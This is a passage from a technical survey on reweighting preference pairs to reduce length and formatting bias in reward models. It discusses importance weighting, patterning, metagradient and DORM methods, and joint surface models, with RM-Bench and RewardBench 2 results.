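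Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend the analysis to weighted losses. On separable data, the weights affect how fast the direction converges but not its limit. If the data are not separable, the model cannot fit every example, and the weights determine how it trades off errors among them.

### Evidence from image and text classifiers

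Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights also lose their effect in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

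The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the runs that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, changing the weights by a factor of thousands made little more difference than changing the seed.

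Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise. In general, the effect of the weights began to fade only long after the networks had fitted the training data perfectly.

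Losing the effect of the weights does more harm when the unweighted solution relies on a surface feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied this with the hair-colour and bird tasks from the Group DRO experiments, weighting each group by the inverse of its size. On the hair-colour task, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Larger networks fitted every training example, and their worst-group error rose above 60%, although their average error fell. On the bird task, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data.

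Their explanation is that training tends towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. A network that relies on the misleading feature has to memorise the examples that go against it. One that relies on the real signal has to memorise the examples where that signal is too noisy to give the right answer. The same count for preference pairs, assuming a quality signal that is right 80% of the time, looks like this:

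| Training data | Pairs to memorise if the model relies on length | Pairs to memorise if it relies on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 900 aligned and 100 conflicting pairs, with any positive weights | 100 | 200 |
| 100 aligned and 100 conflicting pairs, after undersampling | 100 | 40 |
| 600 aligned and 400 conflicting pairs, with any positive weights | 400 | 200 |

In the 900:100 dataset, a model that relies on length has to memorise fewer pairs than one that relies on quality, and weighting does not change either number. Undersampling lowers the number for the quality-based model by deleting aligned pairs it would have had to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues found a matching result on the hair-colour task, where a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of only 15.1%. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that subsampling a class changed the predictions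 of fully trained networks, while weighting did not.

The last row is closer to real preference data, where length imbalances are mild. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse than smaller ones on the minority groups only when the majority was large enough and the misleading feature was no noisier than the real signal. Length is less noisy than quality, because words can be counted exactly and quality is hard to judge. But the majority in a 60:40 split may be too small for larger models to do worse, since they did better when the groups were equal in size. The imbalance can be much greater in some strata, such as pairs with very large length gaps.

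### Ways to keep the weights effective

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, since weights have their strongest effect before the network has fitted every label. L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, can also help by stopping the leads from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of the weights, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalise large coefficients, did not.

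Regularisation preserves the effect of the weights only if the penalty is strong enough to visibly worsen the fit to the training data. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that for very wide networks with a squared-error loss, if the regularised training loss still falls below a small number ε, the weighted network's predictions differ from those of an unweighted, unregularised network by at most order √ε. Byrd and Lipton object that this makes the effect of the weights depend on a seemingly unrelated setting, the strength of the penalty.

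Zhai and colleagues also cover methods that change the weights during training, including Group DRO. Their results for training without a penalty require the weights to settle at positive values. Deleting a pair gives it a weight of zero, so these results don't cover undersampling or trimming. The theory assumes a linear or very wide network and training without early stopping, but they cite studies of real applications in which reweighting did not significantly improve results even with early stopping.

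Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. The logistic loss decays exponentially as the lead m grows, which is why a weight amounts to a fixed shift in the lead. Their loss follows a scaled logistic curve for small leads, then switches to a slower decay:

loss = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β

Here β is the lead at which the loss switches and α controls how quickly it then falls. For a linear model on separable data, the direction of the coefficients converges to the one that minimises Σ wᵢ / (θ·xᵢ)^α, so it depends on the weights. If α is 1 and the pairs have no features in common, each pair's lead is proportional to the cube root of its weight. A pair with a weight of 8 therefore ends up with twice the lead of a pair with a weight of 1, however long training continues.

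The cube root also makes ordinary weights too weak for this loss. In a theoretical example with one class τ times as common as the other, Wang and colleagues show that a weight of about τ³ on the rarer class gives a low error. In their image experiments, they raised the usual weights to a power of 1.5 or 2. In networks that fitted all their training data, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. Early stopping helped both losses, but the new loss still did better on a cat-and-dog task with ten times as many cats as dogs.

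This remedy has a drawback for reward models, because score differences no longer equal log-odds once they pass the switching point. With the settings from the experiments (α and β both 1), a response that raters prefer 99% of the time would get a lead of about 5.6 points instead of 4.6. The weight-ratio identity also fails past that point, so weighting by surface propensities would no longer subtract the intended amount.

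Almost all of these results come from classifiers, mostly of images, and date from 2018 to 2022. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model related to BERT, to predict star ratings from reviews. After each epoch, they gave more weight to reviewers whose ratings the model predicted badly. They report that this generalised better to new reviewers than several earlier methods, including Group DRO. They were not trying to find out whether the effect of weights fades over long training, so the result is only indirect evidence against the objection.

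### Whether reward models meet the conditions

The objection depends on training for long enough to fit the labels, but reward models usually train for one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) gives overfitting as the reason, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends a single epoch. When the network reaches a pair in the first epoch, it has not trained on that pair before, so it cannot have memorised the label. The pair's weight then controls how strongly it changes the patterns the network applies to other pairs. *Patterning in Practice* provides direct evidence that weights can change a reward model trained this way.

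A network can see the same response several times in one pass over the pairs. If a prompt has four responses and the dataset compares each with every other, there are six pairs and each response appears in three. The network could begin to memorise a response from its first two pairs and use that memory on the third. Oversampling creates the same risk by repeating whole pairs within an epoch.

Reward models' held-out accuracy is well below 100%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls 68–75% good. A network can fit its training data perfectly and still score in this range or a little above it. Byrd and Lipton's networks fit all their training images but scored only about 80–85% on test images. In a one-epoch run, however, each pair is effectively held out until the network trains on it. If the network ranks 70% of new pairs correctly, it ranks about 30% incorrectly, and those pairs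 produce large gradients for the weights to scale.

Weights can stop mattering even when some labels are wrong, because a large network can memorise a wrong label that nothing else in the dataset contradicts. When Byrd and Lipton reversed 5% of their training labels, the weights still had little effect by the end of training. If two raters disagree about the same pair, however, no reward model can fit both labels, so the data are not separable and the weights continue to matter.

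Data cleaning can remove the disagreements that keep the weights relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Since a 2–1 split is 67% agreement, this rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

Soft labels, which replace a definite winner with a probability, do not restore the effect of weights either. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model of that name, describes training a reward model with a label of 0.999 for the most reliable pairs and 0.5 for reliable ties. With a label of 0.999, the best score gap is 6.9 points instead of infinite. But a network that can fit every pair exactly would reach that gap whatever the pair's weight.

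The BERT experiment shows that the weights can lose their effect even when training starts from a pretrained network. Pretraining may still improve the solution that long training reaches, because in the theory of Zhai and colleagues that solution depends on the starting point as well as the training examples. A pretrained network that already represents correctness or relevance well would need to memorise fewer pairs to rely on quality. But it may represent length and formatting just as well, so this benefit is plausible but not assured.

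The objection that weights stop mattering in large networks therefore has little force for a reward model trained for one epoch on tens of thousands of distinct pairs. The number of parameters matters less than whether training continues until the network has memorised the pairs.

### What would bring the objection back

Training for several epochs would make memorisation more likely, although a second epoch is not necessarily harmful. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, eight of the 18 best newly trained models had trained for two epochs. That is far fewer than the 100 epochs in the BERT experiment, but the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of memorisation risk, because large networks can memorise small datasets in fewer passes. When Singhal's group trained reward models for several epochs, most score gaps stayed near zero, which suggests that those models were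 far from fitting every pair.

Small datasets are a greater concern. A model with billions of parameters could probably memorise a few hundred pairs quickly, and a length imbalance might leave only a few dozen pairs that conflict with it. Delzer and Bender similarly argue that a network in their image tasks can easily overfit a few minority examples, which then do little to stop it from relying on the misleading feature.

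Long DPO runs face the same risk, since DPO also uses the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the gap on a pair with one label grows. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports training with DPO for one epoch and finding early stopping important for good results. The paper does not test weighting, but a short run is also likely to stop before the weights lose their effect. If a long run is unavoidable, undersampling is safer than loss weighting.

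### A check during training

A developer can test whether the weights still have an effect by training two reward models, one with weights and one without, using the same random seed and data order. Both need the same held-out set of aligned and conflicting pairs, with similar length gaps in the two groups and no pairs that share a prompt with the training data. At regular checkpoints, the developer computes

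length advantage = (average score gap on aligned pairs − average score gap on conflicting pairs) / standard deviation of all the score gaps

where each score gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected). Dividing by the standard deviation matters because scores tend to grow during training. The target is not zero, because aligned pairs can be easier for good reasons, such as better answers being longer. The useful figure is the difference in length advantage between the two runs. If the weights work as intended, the weighted run has the smaller advantage. If the difference shrinks towards zero at later checkpoints, the weights are losing their effect.

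Running the same calculation on a sample of training pairs helps to identify the cause. If the weighted model's gap on conflicting pairs keeps growing in the training sample but stalls or falls on held-out pairs, the model is probably memorising the conflicting training pairs. The developer can then return to an earlier checkpoint, increase the regularisation or switch to undersampling. With 1,000 held-out pairs of each kind, the standard error of one run's length advantage is about 0.04, so smaller changes between checkpoints may be noise.

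Ordinary validation loss is a poor way to decide when to stop training, because the validation pairs usually have the same length pattern as the training pairs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that relying on a misleading feature can reduce the test loss when the test data contain the same correlation. Wang and colleagues instead chose their early-stopping checkpoints by weighted validation accuracy. A developer could do the same with the surface-propensity weights if the validation set has enough conflicting pairs that the result doesn't depend on a few large weights.

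## Weights learned from a reward model's measured behaviour

Comparing a weighted run with an unweighted one shows whether a given set of weights is working. A developer can also choose the behaviour first and then find weights that produce it. This requires a set of test pairs with trustworthy labels and an estimate of how each training pair affects the reward model's loss on that set, but it doesn't require a surface model or a list of features.

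Patterning is the most developed method of this kind for style bias. Wang and Murfet introduced it in *Patterning* (2026), reweighting a small language model's training data to speed up or delay the growth of one circuit. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues applied it to a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 Skywork pairs. They tested on RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness independently.

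### Estimating what each pair does

Wang and colleagues estimate all of these effects from a single trained model, because retraining it once per pair with a little more weight on that pair would take far too much compute. They continue training the model with random noise added to every step and a pull back towards its starting point, and record 400 slightly different versions. They then compare each version's loss on the training pairs with its loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits.

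Some versions happen to do better on a given pair. If the same versions also tend to do better on the Hard split, extra weight on the pair should lower the Hard loss. The estimate, called a susceptibility, is a covariance across the versions:

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair loss − average training loss)

A negative susceptibility means that extra weight on the pair lowers the benchmark loss. The formula includes the average training loss because giving one pair a larger share of the weight leaves less for the others. In theory, the covariance gives the exact effect of a very small change in the weights on the average benchmark loss of such versions. In practice, sampling introduces errors that, according to the paper, theory does not yet describe well.

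### From susceptibilities to weights

The developer next writes down a target, t, which lists the desired change in each benchmark loss. Many sets of weights would produce those changes, and patterning picks the one closest to equal weights, measured by the sum of squared differences. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each benchmark loss and a column for each pair, then

weight of pair j = 1 + α × [χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹t]ⱼ

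where α sets the strength. A toy example with three pairs and two losses shows how this works. The target is to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1.

| Pair | Susceptibility, Easy loss | Susceptibility, Hard loss | Weight at α = 1.5 | Weight at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| B | +1 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

Pair A lowers the loss on Easy and raises it on Hard, as expected of an aligned pair, so its weight falls. Pair B does the opposite, so its weight rises. Pair C raises both losses but keeps its weight, because the target depends only on the difference between them.

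For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues set target changes of +2, −1 and −2 for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. Raising the Easy loss makes sense if reliance on style keeps it low. The targets specify a shift but no stopping point, such as equal accuracy on Easy and Hard, so the strength of the correction depends on α, which Wang and colleagues set to 250 after trying several values and targets. In the formula, these settings correspond to a fall of about 2 in the Hard loss, but the theory holds only for much smaller changes. They treat the formula as a guide to direction only, and describe the direction's success at this strength as an experimental finding.

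A strong correction makes some weights negative, like pair A's at α = 4. With a negative weight, the Bradley-Terry loss would fall without limit as the model's error grew. The researchers therefore swap the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and use the absolute value of the weight. They call this a heuristic because the swapped pair's gradient differs from that of the negatively weighted original. If the originally chosen response leads by 2 points, the swap pushes against that lead 7.4 times as hard as the negative weight would.

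The weights form a rough bell curve with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5.3% of them, or roughly 3,900, are negative. If the curve is close to normal, the effective sample size is about 78% of the dataset. The correlation between a pair's weight and the number of extra words in its chosen response is −0.23, so length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. The weights also correlate weakly with headers and lists, but these correlations almost vanish among pairs of similar length.

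### Results on RM-Bench

Wang and colleagues also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each split in each of five kinds of prompt. Two of the five kinds are safety prompts: harmful requests, which a good assistant should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, which it should answer. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
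|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three losses, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and overall accuracy fell by 0.4. Accuracy on the Normal split, where both responses share a style, fell by 1.5 points. The reward model therefore relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. A milder setting, with a target of +4, −1 and −2 and an α of 100, raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 6.8. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 0.2 points.

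The averages combine very different results. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, which should be about zero for a reward model that ignores style, varies widely between kinds of prompt:

| Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy | No weights | Three losses | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 points | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
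| Benign requests that sound dangerous | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |

With three losses, the gap closed in chat and did not change in code, but it reversed on the benign safety prompts, which is clearly an over-correction. Even in chat, accuracy was about 66% on both Easy and Hard but 74% on Normal, so style differences still caused errors, about equally often in each direction.

The researchers computed the weights from losses on RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts, then scored the reward model on the same prompts. Although the reward model never trained on them, this reuse may make the method look better than it is. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because the researchers consulted it when choosing the target and α. Computing the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing on the other half would have given a more reliable result.

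Results for SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained network, give a rough idea of how much the overlap can matter. According to figures that Wang and colleagues quote, SteerRM raised Hard accuracy on one Llama-based reward model by 9.2 points when its developers identified the features from separate examples, and by 13.2 points when they used examples from RM-Bench.

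The fifteen-loss version is more concerning because it gained 1.7 points on RM-Bench, the benchmark it targeted, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2. Overfitting the weights to RM-Bench could explain this, but so could the increase in reversed labels from 5.3% to 18.1% of all pairs.

### Tracing the failure on benign requests

With the three-loss target, Easy accuracy on the benign safety prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Each of these comparisons is between a helpful answer and a refusal. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for similar pairs in the training data. They found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had negative weights, which trained the reward model to prefer the refusal.

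Length accounts for about 60% of the shortfall, since other pairs with a similarly lopsided length ratio had an average weight of 0.56. The rest is specific to refusals. Inverse-propensity weights on length would also reduce the influence of these pairs, but each would keep a weight above 0.5.

To test the explanation, the researchers reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy on the benign prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 stayed the same. These pairs therefore caused about two-thirds of the drop in Easy accuracy on the benign prompts and contributed nothing to the debiasing.

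A plausible-looking weight can also be wrong for an entire source of data. Skywork includes 22,624 pairs from a collection called Magpie Ultra, whose rejected responses come from a raw language model and often contain stray formatting symbols. These pairs generally lower the benchmark losses, but patterning reduces their weight because they help on Easy more than on Hard.

### Reusing the weights on other models

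Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, whereas a logistic regression on word counts runs in seconds. Wang and colleagues tried to spread this computation over several models by reusing the pair weights from the 9B model to train other reward models on the same pairs. With the three-loss weights, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, while RewardBench 2 scores fell by 3.2 and 2.2 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

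The weak result on Llama suggests that the weights reflect how Gemma models learn as well as the data, since weights that described only the data should help any similar model trained on the same data. Surface propensities, by contrast, depend only on the pairs, so a developer can compute them before choosing a base model.

### A comparison that used length alone

Length has the strongest correlation with the patterning weights of any surface feature, so Wang and colleagues checked whether weights based only on length would do as well. This is the closest published test of the propensity approach to length, although the weights are not propensities. Let z be the number of extra words in the chosen response, minus the average over all pairs and divided by the standard deviation. The weight is then

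0.966 − 2.47 × z if z is between −1 and 1, and 1 otherwise

They trained one reward model with these weights and compared it with single runs of the other two methods.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning, three losses | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Accuracy on Hard rose by 30 points, but the reward model now did much better on Hard than on Easy, so instead of preferring longer, more formatted responses, it had come to prefer shorter, less formatted ones. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

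The formula helps explain this result. The weight is negative whenever z is above 0.39, so the swapping rule reversed the label of every pair with a z between 0.39 and 1. The paper does not report how many pairs this affected. It would be 19% of the dataset, or about 14,100 pairs, if length differences follow a bell curve, and 17% if they follow a double-exponential distribution. Either figure is more than three times the 5.3% that patterning reversed.

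Besides the reversed labels, the baseline has another problem, which is that its slope is extremely steep. The best straight line through patterning's own weights would fall by 0.13 for each standard deviation of length difference, which is the correlation (0.228) times the standard deviation of the weights (0.563). The baseline divides by the correlation instead of multiplying by it, so its slope is 2.47, or 19 times as steep.

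If length differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, longer and shorter responses would win equally often before reweighting. After reweighting, pairs that favour the shorter response would have 92% of the total weight within the reweighted range. Setting the negative weights to zero, instead of reversing the labels, would only reduce this share to 91%. Inverse-propensity weights would keep the share at 50%.

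The weight-ratio identity also shows how strong the correction was. For a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the weight is 0.23 if the longer response won and 1.71 if the shorter one did. These weights would suit a dataset in which the longer response won 88% of the time at that modest gap. In other preference datasets, Singhal's group found that the longer response won only 56% to 63% of the time overall.

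Wang and colleagues say they did not tune the baseline and that a different slope might give a better trade-off. They built it to rule out the possibility that a simple length rule derived from the patterning weights would match patterning itself, and the particular rule they tested did not.

The experiment shows that weights that depend only on length can strongly change a 9-billion-parameter reward model in a single epoch, and that too strong a correction lowers accuracy well beyond the length-biased comparisons. It provides no evidence that properly fitted propensity weights would over-correct in the same way. Those weights are never negative, and their slope comes from how often longer responses actually win. They also apply to the largest length gaps, which this baseline left uncorrected. A fair comparison would fit a surface model to the Skywork labels, train with overlap weights and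 report the same benchmarks.

### Weights learned for accuracy in general

Two other methods learn weights from a trusted set without targeting any specific surface feature. Driss and colleagues use metagradients, which are derivatives of the trained model's loss on the trusted set with respect to the pairs' weights. All weights start at 1. The method trains the reward model for a segment, usually a tenth of the run, and then differentiates back through the training steps. It lowers the weights of pairs that were raising the loss on the trusted set, raises the weights of pairs that were reducing it, and continues to the next segment. This method calculates each pair's effect through the training steps, whereas patterning infers it from small variations around a finished model. Weights cannot fall below zero, so the method never reverses a label.

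The main comparison used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. The trusted set had 6,796 pairs from science, mathematics and coding, with labels from qualified raters or known solutions. On separate pairs from the same fields, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that only kept or discarded pairs. A model that gave both responses in each pair the same score would have a loss of 0.693. The learned weights also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

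The experiment also showed that choosing data for accuracy can shift its length balance. In the full set of votes, the shorter response won 40.3% of the time. Driss and colleagues checked how this changed when three standard methods each kept only the 10% of pairs that seemed most useful for the trusted set. Among those pairs, the shorter response won 80.6% of the time with TracIn, 57.2% with influence functions and 45.3% with TRAK. The first two methods thus reversed the preference for longer responses, although this was not a goal of the selection. All three resulting reward models had losses above 1 on the test pairs. The researchers caution that the check does not establish whether length caused these losses, and it did not cover their own learned weights.

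Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, combine two sources of information about data quality. They first compute a starting weight,

exp(u − γq)

where u measures how much the reward model's predictions vary when parts of the network switch off at random, q measures how far those predictions are from the label, and γ balances the two. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on 50,000 examples scored 90.5% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In a separate comparison, ordinary training scored 85.3%, the starting weights alone 86.4% and the full method 90.2%.

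DORM is poorly suited to removing a length bias. If a reward model already relies on length, it will confidently disagree with the labels of many conflicting pairs. Their low u and high q give these pairs a small starting weight, much as Dr. DPO would. The validation data also come from the same five datasets as the training data, so the two probably share some surface patterns. For efficiency, Zhang and colleagues learn one weight per dataset, which cannot separate aligned from conflicting pairs within a dataset.

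DORM and patterning gave opposite treatment to OffsetBias, a dataset of pairs built to counter stylistic and other biases in judge models. DORM reduced the dataset's average weight from 0.16 to 0.06 during training, which the DORM paper interprets as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. Patterning with fifteen losses gave OffsetBias pairs more weight than the average Skywork pair, because they tend to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. A learned weight measures how useful a pair is for a particular target, so it is not a general quality score.

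### A trusted set or a list of features

Propensity weights require a developer to name and measure the surface features, but they use only the labels already in the training data. Learned weights require trusted pairs instead of a list of features, but someone still has to choose which features those pairs test. RM-Bench, for example, can expose a preference for length and Markdown only because its designers varied those two features.

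In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used 2,629 trusted pairs, in which the chosen response was both helpful and short, to find length-biased labels. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 pairs so that the longer response won, then estimated how much each training pair raised the loss on the trusted set. These estimates identified the reversed labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods did. A similar approach for sycophancy used only 171 trusted pairs.

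Such a one-sided set is good for finding suspicious labels, but using it as the sole target for learning weights would encourage over-correction, because penalising length would lower the loss on every trusted pair. A safer set would include some correct answers that are longer than the incorrect ones, some that are shorter and some that are about the same length. Because this set records which answer is correct, it can also penalise weights that suppress useful information along with length, which a surface model cannot detect.

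The trusted set must also be large enough to guide many weights. In some of Driss and colleagues' runs with 3,000 trusted pairs, the first few updates improved the test loss and later ones overfitted the trusted set. But using all the trusted data to choose weights is not always best. When they divided a fixed supply of science and coding pairs, using 250 to guide the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than using all of them for either purpose.

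A few hundred trusted pairs could also improve propensity weights. A developer could fit the surface model as usual, raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, and choose the power that gives the lowest loss on trusted pairs with a balanced mix of styles. Only one number is learned from the trusted set, so the risk of overfitting is small, and each candidate power requires one ordinary training run. If the best power were close to zero, the full correction would probably be removing a preference that is present in the trusted labels.

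## Several surface features at once, and bias that moves to a feature left out

Most of the examples so far weight pairs by length alone. But responses differ in several surface features at once, and these tend to go together, since a longer response usually has more headings and lists. If the weights use one feature while raters respond to another, the reward model can still learn the raters' preference and also learn to penalize a feature they never considered.

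### Length weights when raters respond to formatting

Suppose raters look only at formatting. Let f be +1 if the first response has more formatting and −1 if it has less, and let z record length in the same way. The log-odds that the first response wins are equal to f, so the more formatted response wins 73% of the time. Length has no effect on the raters, but the more formatted response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The longer response therefore wins with probability

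0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

which is 0.57 in log-odds. A developer who measures only length would see an ordinary length bias and weight the pairs to remove it. By the weight-ratio identity, the best score difference is then

f − 0.57z

Formatting still adds a full point, and the longer response now loses 0.57 points for its length.

Simple checks miss both problems. In the weighted data, the longer response wins exactly half the time. On the original pairs, the longer response's average lead falls from 0.60 points to 0.03, which looks like a nearly perfect correction. The more formatted response's average lead also falls, from 1 point to 0.66, but only because that response is usually longer and incurs the length penalty.

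The penalty becomes obvious when a system selects responses by their scores. Suppose a third of a language model's responses are long and formatted, a third are short and plain, a sixth are long and plain, and a sixth are short and formatted. Among pairs that differ in both features, the long response is then the formatted one in the same 80% of cases. In best-of-16 sampling, the unweighted reward model picks a long response 67% of the time. The length-weighted model does so 5% of the time, because at least one of the 16 responses is nearly always short and formatted. Both models pick a formatted response almost every time.

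### One propensity for all the measured features

The remedy is a joint surface model that predicts the label from all the measured features together. In this example, the regression gives formatting a coefficient of 1 and length a coefficient of 0. Pairs in which the more formatted response won get a weight of 0.68, pairs in which it lost get 1.86, and length does not affect the weights. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, likewise used one regression to fit all the style features in its adjusted rankings.

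Fitting a separate model for each feature and multiplying the weights does not work. The formatting weights would subtract f and the length weights would subtract 0.57z, even though the length pattern is only a by-product of the formatting pattern. The table shows the resulting scores, assuming the score is a weighted sum of the two features, with a short, plain response set to zero.

| Response | No weights | Length weights | Separate weights, multiplied | Joint weights |
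|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, formatted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, formatted | 1 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Short, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, plain | 0 | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0 |

Joint weights cost more data. Here the effective sample size is 79% of the dataset, compared with 92% for length weights, because formatting predicts the label better than length does. The cost grows with the number of features. Suppose each feature difference has three levels (less, the same or more), all equally common and unrelated to the other features, and each step adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning. For a dataset of 75,000 pairs:

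| Features | Strata | Average pairs per stratum | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25,000 | 1.2 | 97% |
| 3 | 27 | 2,778 | 2.2 | 92% |
| 5 | 243 | 309 | 4.2 | 87% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.3 | 27.8 | 74% |

With k features there are 3ᵏ strata. Swapping the two responses matches each stratum with its mirror image, which nearly halves the number to estimate but does not slow the growth. With ten features, there are too many strata to count wins in each. A logistic model needs only ten coefficients, but it assumes that the features' effects are additive. If raters like lists in long answers and dislike them in short ones, the model needs an extra term, such as the difference in lists multiplied by the average length of the two responses.

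Wins and losses also overlap less. A response that has more of all ten features wins 98% of the time, so pairs in which it loses are rare and get the largest weights. Overlap weighting would keep those weights below 1, but such lopsided pairs would then contribute little.

Strong correlation between features makes their separate effects harder to estimate. If length and formatting agreed in 99% of pairs, the standard error of each coefficient would be about five times as large as with unrelated features. The surface model would still predict well on those pairs, where only the sum of the two effects matters. It would make errors on short, formatted responses and long, plain ones, which are rare in the data but may become common once a language model trains against the reward.

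### Choosing the features

Countable features are the easiest to include. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured five: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. They tested the reward model FsfairX on aligned and conflicting pairs for each feature. For paragraph breaks, accuracy was 93.2% on aligned pairs and 75.6% on conflicting pairs. For exclamation marks, it was 90.8% and 71.1%. For word overlap, accuracy was slightly higher on the conflicting pairs, so there is less reason to include that feature in the surface model.

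Subtracting a fixed penalty per character raised accuracy on conflicting pairs from 75.6% to 86.6% for paragraphs and from 71.1% to 77.3% for exclamation marks. A length correction can therefore improve results for features it does not include. But this may not mean that the bias toward those features fell, because in the formatting example the average lead for formatted responses also shrank while the formatting coefficient stayed the same. Only pairs of similar length can show whether the correction reduced the bias toward a feature or only the effect of the length that comes with it.

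Shinoda and colleagues also corrected all five biases at once by fixing selected neurons at their median activations. Accuracy on conflicting paragraph pairs fell by about one point for both reward models they tried. The researchers suspect that the corrections interact, but they leave this to future work. The bold-text results are also limited because the test seems to have included only about three conflicting pairs. Every score on those pairs was either 66.67% or 100%.

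A developer may not need to correct for every misleading feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier with one real signal and several misleading features. It removes a misleading feature by editing the training inputs to make that feature random. If the real signal outweighs the remaining misleading features combined, the classifier is right even when they all point the wrong way. Removing the strongest misleading feature first is the most efficient order.

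Accuracy in the worst group of examples never falls as the edits cover more features, but other groups can get worse. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for being the better response, 0.8 for being longer and 1.2 for having more formatting. A better response that is longer but plainer then scores 0.6 points above the worse one. Once the length bias is removed, it scores 0.2 below, because length had been offsetting the formatting bias. A better response that is both shorter and plainer goes from 1 point below the worse one to 0.2 below.

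This guarantee assumes that the features are independent within each label. If they were, length weights would remove exactly the length effect, and Alavi's result would apply to them too. In the formatting example, length and formatting are still correlated within each label, so length weights create a penalty on length. Both the old formatting bias and this new penalty then lower the score of a good answer that is long and plain, which makes the worst case worse.

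Adding more features can also weaken the quality signal. Ten style measurements together may predict which answer is correct, even if none of them predicts it well alone, and the weights would then suppress part of that signal. A developer can test for this by running the surface model on pairs with verified answers. If it picks the correct answer much more often than chance, the features contain information about quality.

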